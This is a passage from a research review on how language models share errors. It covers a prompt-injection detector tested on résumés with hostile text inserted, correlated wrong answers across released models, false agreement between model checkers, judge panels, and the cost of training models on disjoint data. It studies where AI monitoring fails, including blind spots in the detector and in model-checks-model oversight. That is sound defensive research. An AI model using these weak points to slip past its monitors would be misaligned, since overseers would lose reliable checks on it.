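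Le Mercier and colleagues built CLASP, a detector that screens documents for malicious text before they reach another model. It runs each document through a Mamba model, where hostile text tends to cause sharp spikes in activity. A separate classifier uses this activity to label each token as safe or malicious. The classifier processes each token's features separately, which makes it harder for it to memorize whole phrases from the training examples.

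CLASP was tested on 2,483 résumés, each in three versions: the original, one with hostile text inserted, and one with harmless text inserted in the same places. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malicious items caught, was 99.3% for identifying malicious documents. When the hostile text had a different structure from anything in training, the score fell to 91.6% for documents and 79.2% for individual tokens.

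CLASP may perform worse in ordinary use than these scores suggest. A third of the test documents were malicious, and if only one in 1,000 were, a much larger share of the alarms would be false. The tests also used only 15 examples of hostile text, so attackers could find patterns that CLASP handles less well. It processes about 1,000 tokens per second and needs less than 4 gigabytes of graphics memory, so developers could run it alongside other defenses with little overhead.

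## Surveys of shared errors among released models

Researchers can also measure shared errors by giving the same questions to many released models. These surveys count how often models fail together, which the matched comparisons do not, and they cover models that people might use to check other models. But released models differ in many ways at once, so the surveys are much better at showing that models share errors than at explaining why.

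### How often models give the same wrong answer

The largest survey, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used answers from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford's Helm. For each pair of models, it measured how often their answers matched on the questions that both got wrong. Unlike error consistency, this measure counts two different wrong answers as disagreement.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
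|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Options per question | mostly 10 | 4 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer, random choice | 13% | 33% |
| Pairs above the random rate | 100% | 97.5% |

The random rate is a weak baseline because some wrong options are usually more plausible than others. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and models that miss it choose them 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. Two models that both miss it and choose independently would pick the same wrong option 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 54% of the time. The average agreement of 60% on Helm could therefore come largely from the questions.

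Some pairs are too similar for that explanation, even when the models come from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although neither company has publicly described a connection between the models.

More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong. On Helm, the study's regression predicts a match rate of 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with a measure that multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds the products. If both models give the same wrong option a probability of 90%, the sum is about 0.81. If both give it 40% and each of three other options 20%, the sum is 0.28, though their top answers still match.

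This trend may mean that better models are converging on the same misconceptions, but it may also arise because better models miss a different set of questions. Suppose the answer key is wrong on 2% of questions and all good models give the true answer to those. The models then appear to share an error on each one. These questions make up a fifteenth of the joint errors of two models that miss the same 30% of the test, but a third if the models miss the same 6%.

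Whatever their cause, matching errors distort grading when one model judges another. The researchers used the most accurate model from each company as a judge and counted another model's answer as correct if it matched the judge's. This method overestimated the accuracy of models that were less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company. Suppose the judge is right on 80% of questions, the other model on 70%, and both on 65%. Both are then wrong on 15%. If 60% of those wrong answers match, 65 + 9 = 74% of the other model's answers would be counted as correct. If a third matched, the figure would be 70%, the other model's true accuracy.

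The study also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% would get no interviews. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model to rank résumés, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates, so the difference may not all be due to error. Still, if one firm's model underrates an applicant, other firms' models may do the same.

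### What "architecture" means in these surveys

When two models both got a Hugging Face question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company (by 6.6 percentage points), had the same "base architecture" (by 7.6 points), or were similar in size. These factors and accuracy together explained 34% of the variation between pairs in how often their wrong answers matched.

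In the second figure, "architecture" means the name of the software class that loads the model, such as LlamaForCausalLM or Qwen2ForCausalLM, according to the study's appendix. The figure therefore doesn't measure what this report calls architecture. Both of these classes are transformers with minor differences. Most of the 349 models are fine-tuned or merged versions of a few pretrained ones, so two models with the same label often started from the same weights and learned from the same pretraining text.

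Some of the architecture labels are also wrong. One developer converted a version of Qwen 2.5 to the Llama format, so the study treats it as having the same architecture as Llama 3 and a different architecture from the original Qwen model.

Better labels alone would not separate architecture from data, because the two usually change together among released models and companies seldom disclose their training text in enough detail to include it in a regression. The results therefore fit equally well whether the 7.6-point effect comes entirely from data or entirely from architecture.

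The Hugging Face sample contains one model without attention, Falcon3-Mamba-7B, which appears in 348 of the 60,726 pairs. Helm includes three versions of Jamba, a hybrid. The study gives no separate results for any of these models. Its data are public, so anyone could easily compare Falcon3-Mamba's errors with those of Falcon3-7B, a transformer from the same company, though this would not be a matched comparison.

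In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, Fukui (2026) asked models from four companies (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3) ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems. All four were wrong on 172 of the 3,000 questions, usually because they attributed a feature to a script that lacks it. Fukui attributes this convergence to the text the models learned from, which is plausible, but also calls it "architecture-independent", which uses the word "architecture" loosely. DeepSeek-V3 is a transformer, and nothing published suggests that the other three are anything else. As far as anyone outside the companies knows, the experiment compared models from different companies that share the same general type of architecture.

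### From error correlation to false agreement

The important quantity for oversight is how often two models accept the same false claim. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) expresses this rate in terms of each model's error rate and the correlation between the two models' errors.

Take a set of false claims. Let E₁ be 1 when the first model accepts a claim and 0 when it rejects it, and define E₂ the same way for the second model. The averages of E₁ and E₂ are the error rates p₁ and p₂. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both models accept the claim, so its average is the rate of false agreement, FA. By definition, the covariance of E₁ and E₂ is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

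covariance = FA − p₁p₂

The correlation r is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. A quantity that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives

FA = p₁p₂ + r √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and r = 0.36, false agreement is 0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16, or about 9.8%. The table gives the result for other values.

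| Error correlation | Both error rates 20% | Both error rates 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.26 | 8.2% | 3.3% |
| 0.36 | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 10.0% |

When two models each have a 20% error rate, lowering their error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement by 1.6 percentage points, while halving both error rates instead reduces it by 5.5 points. A less correlated checker can increase false agreement if it is also less accurate. For example, two models with 10% error rates and a correlation of 0.4 have 4.6% false agreement, while two with 20% error rates and a correlation of 0.1 have 5.6%.

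### Pairing models from different families

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion weights on true and false claims from five datasets. Their main results come from probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether the model represents a claim as true. A mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activity for true claims and the average for false ones, and a logistic probe uses logistic regression to fit a boundary between the activity for true and false claims.

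| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Correlation was lower across families than within them for both kinds of probe, but false agreement was slightly lower with one and slightly higher with the other. Part of the reason is that two of the five families, GPT-J and OLMo, had only one model each, so those models could appear only in cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than average. Without them, false agreement with mass-mean probes was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across families. With logistic probes, it was 8.4% in both cases.

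Choosing a checker from another family gained at most about one point. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so measuring the particular pair is far more useful. Choosing the least correlated pair was a poor substitute for that measurement. On a set of short factual statements, that pair had 4.9% false agreement, and the best pair had 0.6%.

Reading the models' internal activity didn't make their errors more independent either. False agreement was 13.3% with the models' own yes-or-no answers, adjusted to accept as many claims as the mass-mean probes did, and 9.1% with the probes. Nearly all of the improvement came from the first term of the formula, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the correlation term fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%.

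These families mostly share the same kind of architecture. Gemma, Llama, OLMo and GPT-J are transformers, and so are most of the Qwen models in the study. One possible exception is "Qwen3-27B", a name that matches no model in the original Qwen3 series and may refer to a later model with a hybrid architecture. The study also describes six models as "hybrid thinking models", but this only means that users can switch their reasoning on or off. One model with a hybrid architecture among 15 would be too few to test the effect of architecture. The families do differ in training data, though probably much less than a web crawl differs from a collection of Reddit comments.

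### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Calculating any of these rates requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to establish a minimum rate without knowing this. They paired each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true.

Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. If both accept the true claim in 6 of those 10, the check reveals a shared error rate of at least 6%. In the other 4 pairs, at least one model rejects the true claim. If both reject it, the check can't distinguish their shared error from agreement on the truth.

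This limits the check most where the models are consistent. In the three datasets with longer texts, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted after their answers were adjusted were false, but the check could guarantee only 2% to 11%. A confident misconception that two models learned from the same text would usually pass the check, because each model would accept the misconception and reject its opposite.

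### How many independent votes a panel has

Adding judges helps much less than one would expect from their number. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key for each of 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people.

Kohli converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, r, into a number of independent votes. The average of k equally correlated votes varies as much as the average of

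effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones. With nine judges and r = 0.391, this gives 9 / 4.128, or about 2.2. However many judges with the same correlation join the panel, the number can never exceed 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two related tests, the panel did worse than its best member, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

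Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. The average correlation was 0.389 between families and about 0.436 within them, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different families. A panel with only the best judge from each of the seven families had 1.9 effective votes.

Some of the correlation must come from the items. Many were chosen because people disagree about them, so a shared "error" may be a reasonable reading that most annotators didn't share. Kohli estimates that independent judges would have reached about 94% even after allowing for difficulty, but measures difficulty by how much people disagreed, which would miss items that are easy for people but hard for every model. Ambiguity doesn't explain all of the correlation, though. The panel had only 2.7 effective votes on 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on a test of choosing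 the better of two responses.

Kohli concludes that progress requires models that "genuinely differ in how they process information", but leaves open whether different architectures would provide this. The panel can't be used to test this, because its five open models are all transformers, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google haven't published full details of the other four models' designs. By the same formula, new architectures that halved the correlation to about 0.2 would raise nine judges from 2.2 to 3.5 effective votes.

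### Questions that every model gets wrong

Correlations between pairs of models can't fully describe how a larger group shares errors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) gives an example with three models that are each wrong half the time. In both cases below, any two are wrong together on exactly a quarter of the questions, as if their errors were independent.

| Number of models wrong | Case A | Case B |
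|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 75% |
| 2 | 75% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 25% |
| Majority vote correct | 25% | 75% |
| At least one model correct | 100% | 75% |

The pairwise correlation is zero in both cases, yet a majority vote is three times as accurate in case B. However, all three models are wrong on some questions in case B, which never happens in case A, and no way of choosing among their answers can succeed on those questions. Chen calls the share of such questions β. Any system that outputs one of its members' answers has an accuracy of at most 1 − β, whether it votes, picks a model for each question or passes hard questions to a stronger model.

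If all models fail on some of the same questions, adding more models of the same kind soon does little to reduce the share of questions that every model gets wrong. Suppose all models fail on the same 5% of questions, and each errs independently 20% of the time on the rest. One model is then wrong on 24% of questions, three are all wrong on 5.8%, and ten are all wrong on 5.0%.

Chen measured β on several tests, using up to 67 models from 21 providers.

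| Test | Models | All wrong | Best single model | Upper limit for any choice among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, mathematics | 67 | 17 of 330 | 83.6% | 94.8% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 | 82.5% | 92.1% |
| GPQA, multiple-choice science | 52 | 0 of 130 | 84.6% | 100% |

On MATH-500, a standard statistical model that used the correlations between every pair of models predicted that all the models would fail on the same 2.3% of problems. The actual figure was 5.2%.

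The 100% for GPQA is misleading because, on a multiple-choice test, a large enough group of models will almost always produce a correct answer, even if no model knows it. If 52 models guessed at random among four options, the chance that all of them would miss a given question is less than one in a million. When Chen removed the options and had the models write their own answers, there were 10 questions out of 79 that every model got wrong.

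The upper limits also assume that someone can tell which model is right. Chen built several systems to choose a model for each question in a mix of ordinary tests. The best of them achieved only 9% of the possible improvement over the best single model, and that gain could have been due to chance.

Different models can still be worth combining if they are about equally accurate, as in the experiments with image classifiers. Chen compared a vote among three different models of similar accuracy with a vote among three answers from the best one. Errors correlated at about 0.42 between the different models and 0.80 between repeated answers from the same model. The three-model vote was 2.7 points more accurate on average. When Chen combined models without matching their accuracy, the majority vote was usually less accurate than the best model alone.

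Unlike the judge panel, Chen's 67 models include at least eight hybrids from four companies: Jamba, Qwen3-Next, two versions of Qwen 3.5, three of Nemotron 3, and IBM's Granite 4.0-H. Chen doesn't compare the hybrids with the transformers, but all 67 models failed on the same 17 MATH-500 problems, so the hybrids did no better than the transformers on those.

This is weak evidence about architecture in general. Some of the 17 may reflect faulty grading or unfinished answers, since 83.6% is a low best score for current models on this test. Chen guarded against faulty grading in the programming test by keeping only problems whose known solution passed. The hybrids also contain attention and may have learned from much of the same text as the transformers. The group appears to include no purely recurrent model and no diffusion model, so it can't show whether one would have solved a problem that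 all the others missed.

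## Estimates of what it would take to train frontier models on disjoint data

If models inherit mistakes from their training text, giving each model different text will reduce their shared mistakes only if the texts contain different errors. Two random halves of one web crawl share no documents but contain much the same errors. If 30% of the pages that discuss a question get it wrong, and each half receives 1,000 pages on that question, the share of wrong pages in a half will typically be within one or two percentage points of 30%. To get different mistakes, a developer has to divide the text by something that changes its content, such as source, language, period or author.

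### What random halves have in common

Krishna (2026), in *Forecasting Corpus-Sampling Disagreement in Masked Text Reconstruction*, uses an identity that shows why a random split helps so little. Take two predictors trained in the same way on independent samples of equal size from one source. On average,

squared difference between the predictors = 2 × variance of one predictor

The variance measures how much a predictor's output changes from one training sample to another. Systematic errors appear whatever the sample, so they cancel out of the difference between two models trained on disjoint samples, and the mean squared difference is twice the variance. Suppose that figure is 0.02 and each model has a mean squared error of 0.05 beyond unavoidable noise. The variance is then 0.01, and the remaining 0.04, or 80% of the error, is common to both models. More text shrinks the variance but doesn't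 correct falsehoods in the source, so most of the error that large models still make could easily be systematic.

Krishna trained pairs of very small masked diffusion language models on separate samples of children's stories, Wikipedia text or news. When each sample grew from about 33,000 to 131,000 tokens, the disagreement within pairs fell by 73% to 82%. It would have fallen by 75% if disagreement were inversely proportional to sample size. The news models agreed most closely, even though they had learned little beyond how common each word is.

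Image generators show the same effect at a larger scale. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023) removed near-identical photographs from a collection of faces, split the rest into non-overlapping sets, and trained a diffusion model on each. With 100,000 pictures per set, the two models turned the same random noise into nearly identical faces, though a few noise samples still produced different ones. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) replicated this but found that the models diverged when the picture contained only a little noise. *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization* (2026) reports that earlier studies traced much of the agreement to simple statistics that the sets share, and found similar agreement between different architectures.

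None of these experiments counted factual errors. The best evidence about errors is still the heavy overlap Meding and colleagues found between the errors of networks trained on separate halves of ImageNet. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a group of classifiers, each trained on part of a dataset, was no more accurate than a single classifier trained on all of it.

### What different sources might change

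Data of a different kind can change a model's errors much more, as the Stylized-ImageNet experiment showed. Results from Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues are consistent with this. Adding ALIGN to EfficientNet-B3, which was trained on ImageNet, raised accuracy from 80.9% to 84.9%, while adding it to BiT raised accuracy only from 82.9% to 83.2%. Shared data might explain the smaller gain, because the study's list of these pairs gives Google's JFT collection as the training data for both BiT and ALIGN. But the study elsewhere mentions a separate dataset for ALIGN, and BiT was more accurate to begin with, so the evidence for this explanation is weak.

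For language models, Mayilvahanan and colleagues showed that the choice of text collection shifts loss curves, but they didn't compare the models' errors. No one appears to have trained two large language models on different kinds of text, with everything else fixed, and published how often they gave the same wrong answer. If the Platonic representation hypothesis is right, such models might still end up partly alike. It is therefore easier to estimate what a split would require than how much it would help, which is mostly guesswork.

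### How much text there is

Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data* (2024) estimates that the usable stock of public human-written text is equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This includes a two- to fivefold increase to account for training on the same text several times. Without repetition, the central estimate is about 60 to 150 trillion. Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024) gives a similar range for high-quality web text, 60 to 160 trillion. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that Common Crawl, the public web archive most developers start from, probably contains more than 100 trillion tokens before spam and duplicates are removed.

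The sizes of recent training sets come from the developers' technical reports: *Olmo 3* (2025), *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The last column of the table shows how many complete, disjoint sets of each size would fit into 60 to 150 trillion tokens.

| Model | Training tokens | Disjoint sets available |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.9 trillion | 10 to 25 |
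| Trinity Large | 17 trillion | 3 to 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 1 to 4 |
| Qwen3 | 36 trillion | 1 to 4 |

The comparison is rough because the training totals include repeated and model-written text. Still, the world probably has enough text to train two or three models of the largest disclosed size on disjoint data, but not ten.

A single developer may have much less. The Olmo 3 team started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. Filtering, which kept only English text, left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. With scientific papers, code and other sources, the pool came to 9.3 trillion tokens, which is too small for two separate sets of 5.9 trillion tokens. The final mix used only about a third of the web documents in the pool, chosen by topic and quality. A second model could train on the rest without sharing any web pages, but it would mostly get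 the text the team had considered less useful.

Some kinds of text are scarcer than others. Educating Silicon estimates that there are under 0.8 trillion tokens of public code and about 1 trillion tokens of academic articles. Olmo 3's training mix already repeats its code about 3 times and its mathematical web pages about 4.5 times. If two models each got half of these documents but trained on as many tokens, each would repeat its code about 6 times and its mathematical web pages about 9 times. The Olmo 3 team limited repetition to roughly 4 to 7 times.

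### The cost in accuracy

In the scaling law introduced earlier, splitting the data k ways multiplies the data term, B / D^β, by k^β. With an exponent of 0.3, a two-way split would raise the term by 23% and a four-way split by 52%. Merrill and colleagues fitted a lower exponent for transformers, 0.213, which gives increases of 16% and 34%. Their exponent for hybrids, 0.219, gives almost the same increases.

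The total loss rises by a much smaller percentage, because this term is a small part of it. The next table uses Merrill and colleagues' other fit, in which β is 0.22 and B is 94.9 for transformers. It starts from a training set the size of Olmo 3's.

| Split | Tokens per model | Data term | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.93 trillion | 0.147 | 0 |
| Two ways | 2.97 trillion | 0.171 | 0.024 |
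| Four ways | 1.48 trillion | 0.199 | 0.052 |

Olmo 3 7B had a loss of 2.17, so splitting the data two ways would raise the loss by about 1%, and splitting it four ways would raise it by about 2.4%. A model trained on half the data would give the correct token about 2.4% less probability on a typical prediction. A better architecture, such as a hybrid, could nearly make up for this. B is 83.7 for hybrids, so a hybrid trained on half the data would have a data term of 0.151, close to the transformer's 0.147 when trained on all the data.

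The law is only approximate at this scale. Merrill and colleagues fitted it to models with up to about 1 billion weights, and its prediction for the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 was off by 0.03 nats, more than the estimated increase in loss from a two-way split. The error in a difference between two predictions may be smaller. Average loss also reveals little about what happens to rare facts. If only one document states a fact, a split leaves one of the two models without it, so that model can't correct the other's mistakes about it.

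Splitting the data is worthwhile only if the error correlation falls enough to offset the loss of accuracy. In the earlier example of two models with error rates of 20% and an error correlation of 0.36, false agreement was 9.8%. Gorbett and colleagues define coverage as the share of the more accurate model's errors on which the other model disagrees, and in this example it is 51%. If separate data lowered the correlation to 0.26, the figure they found for models from different families, coverage would rise to 59% at the same error rates. The split would reduce false agreement as long as the models' error rates stayed below 22.8%. If random halves lowered the correlation only to 0.35, the limit would be 20.3%, and even a slight loss of accuracy would cancel the benefit.

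### The cost in computation

Training takes about 6 × weights × tokens operations, according to *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026). Two models that each train once on half of a dataset therefore need no more computation in total than one model of the same size trained on all of it. Training two full-strength models would take more computation, but the increase would be the same if they shared data.

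Allen-Zhu estimates that training a model with 8 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens costs about $100,000. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion weights for each token and trained on 33 trillion tokens, which takes about 200 times as much computation and would cost roughly $20 million at the same rate. This figure leaves out failed runs, preliminary experiments, post-training, staff and the preparation of a second dataset. *Common Corpus* (2025) names data preparation as one of the main costs of training a language model.

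### Training on the same text more than once

A developer can partly compensate for a smaller dataset by repeating it. For example, if a second pass were worth 80% as much as new text, half a dataset read twice would be worth 90% of the full dataset. The data term would rise by about 2% instead of 16%, but each model would need twice the computation of a single pass over that half.

Each further pass over the same data helps less, and *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* describes a limit on the total gain from repetition. Too many passes can also make a model worse. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), models with 300 million weights trained repeatedly on 200 million tokens eventually overfit, and their loss on new text rose.

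A common rule of thumb allows about four passes over the training data. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) finds that this holds only for models with about 3 billion weights trained on roughly 20 tokens per weight, and it recommends fewer passes as either number grows. Olmo 3 7B was trained on about 850 tokens per weight, so developers of large, heavily trained models probably can't rely on four useful passes.

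Longer training also increased disagreement between Krishna's paired models in all nine conditions. Repeating data might therefore make models trained on separate data less alike. But if they differ because each has memorized chance features of its own sample, the difference does not make either model a better check on the other.

### Why a clean split is difficult

Popular text exists in many copies. The Olmo 3 team found that 67% of its filtered web documents were exact duplicates, so each distinct document appeared about three times on average. The team then discarded 23% of the remaining documents as near-duplicates. If a developer randomly assigned each copy of a page to one of two datasets, a page with three copies would end up in both 75% of the time, and a page with ten copies 99.8% of the time. To keep the datasets disjoint, a developer therefore has to remove duplicates before splitting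 or keep each cluster of copies in one dataset.

Even that doesn't separate claims that writers repeat in their own words. If ten websites independently repeat a false story about a historical figure, a random split will almost certainly put it on both sides. Dividing the data by website would have the same result unless all ten sites happened to fall on one side.

Splitting the archive's snapshots by crawl date would not by itself produce disjoint datasets. *Krutrim LLM* (2024) reports that about 2 billion of the 3 billion pages in a typical snapshot had also appeared in earlier ones. A crawl date records when a program visited a page, which may be years after someone wrote it.

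No developer wants to give up sources such as Wikipedia and code. Wikipedia makes up only 0.04% of Olmo 3's training mix, so leaving it out of one model would hardly change the token count. But other websites copy and paraphrase it, so much of its content would remain. Leaving out code would remove more data, about 7% of the mix. A developer could train the models on the same code and split only the prose, but the models might then make the same programming mistakes.

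Filters can make separate collections more alike. The Olmo 3 team trained a classifier to score web pages for quality, using some new examples and some that had also been used to build DCLM, an earlier open dataset. Two developers who started from different websites but used the same classifier would both keep pages that resemble those examples.

Overlap from model-written text may be the hardest to remove. Qwen's developers used Qwen2.5 models to write trillions of tokens for Qwen3 and to clean up text extracted from documents. After its main pretraining stage, Olmo 3 trained on reasoning written by Qwen's QwQ, Gemini and a Llama-based model. DatologyAI, an outside supplier, generated over 8 trillion tokens for Trinity Large's dataset, including about 6.5 trillion tokens of rephrased web text. If several developers buy from the same supplier or use the same model to write their data, their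 training sets can contain the same errors even if they share no sentences. Ordinary web pages now also contain model-written text, usually unlabeled.

### How to check a split

The Olmo 3 team's methods for removing duplicates could also test whether two datasets overlap. A program first looks for documents with identical text, then for nearly identical documents, then for repeated passages of at least 500 bytes. This would find copied text but not the same claim in different words.

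A developer could test whether the two sides differ in distribution by training a classifier to guess which side a document came from. With a random split, it should do no better than 50%. A high score would show that the sides differ, though perhaps only in formatting or style. Counting how often each side asserts and corrects known misconceptions would be more informative.

The decisive test is to train models and compare their mistakes. A first experiment would need only three models, two trained on random halves of one collection and a third trained on the same amount of text from other sources. If the third model's errors correlated with those of the first two as strongly as the first two models' errors correlated with each other, changing the sources would not have made its errors more independent. At Allen-Zhu's price, training three models with 8 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens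 each would cost about $300,000. Repeating the experiment with other seeds would cost more but would show how much of any difference was due to chance.

Smaller pilot experiments would answer narrower questions. To choose its data mix, the Olmo 3 team trained models with 30 million weights on 3 billion tokens, each using about 1/460,000 of the computation of the final 7-billion-weight run. Models this small store too few facts to be tested for shared misconceptions, but training them could show whether two collections produce different loss curves. Krishna's forecasts of disagreement between models use only word counts, without a neural network. Their correlation with the actual disagreement was 0.48 across passages from children's stories, but only 0.18 for news.

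### The options available now

Separately generated synthetic data would get around the shortage of human text. In 2024, Epoch AI wrote that synthetic data had reliably improved models only in narrow areas such as mathematics and code. Developers now use it on a much larger scale, for example to train Trinity Large and Qwen3. But two teacher models trained on the same web text may pass on the same misconceptions, and rephrasing a false article normally leaves it false. Synthetic data is more promising where a program can check it, as with code and some mathematics, because the check removes errors from either teacher.

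**Licensed private data** is more likely to contain something new. Educating Silicon estimates that private code amounts to about 20 trillion tokens, some 25 times the public amount. Epoch AI thinks developers are unlikely to use private data such as instant messages on a large scale, because of legal problems and because competing companies control it. Buying rights to published text would be expensive. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) cites an estimate that paying the writers of pretraining data would cost billions of dollars even at low wages. A frontier developer could probably afford one large private collection more easily than enough of them to fill a whole training set.

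A date-limited model, trained only on text from before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, would have far less model-written text in its training data. It would also lack information about later events, so it couldn't be used to check claims about them. Old misconceptions would remain a problem, since newer text repeats many of them.

**Single-language models** are attractive because people who write in different languages often rely on different sources. Educating Silicon estimates that Common Crawl has about 18 trillion tokens of good text in all languages other than English combined, but most of these languages individually have far too little for a frontier model. Developers often fill the gap with synthetic text. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes Portuguese models whose developers had three Qwen2.5 models generate 9.3 billion tokens. About 43% of that text started from three mostly English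 collections of web pages, mathematics and synthetic textbooks. A Portuguese model built this way could easily inherit errors from both English text and Qwen. A model that knew only Portuguese would also need a translator to check English answers, and the translator could introduce mistakes.

**Openly licensed text** is the easiest option to try. The Common Pile contains 8 terabytes of it from 30 sources, and *Common Corpus* describes another large collection. At the ratio of bytes to tokens in Olmo 3's web data, 8 terabytes is about 1.8 trillion tokens. By the scaling law, a model trained once on that amount would have a data term about 30% higher than one trained on Olmo 3's full mix. Developers would also need to remove openly licensed works, including Wikipedia and much public code, from the other model's training set. The two models would learn from quite different mixtures of text,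 but nobody appears to have measured whether such a pair makes different mistakes.
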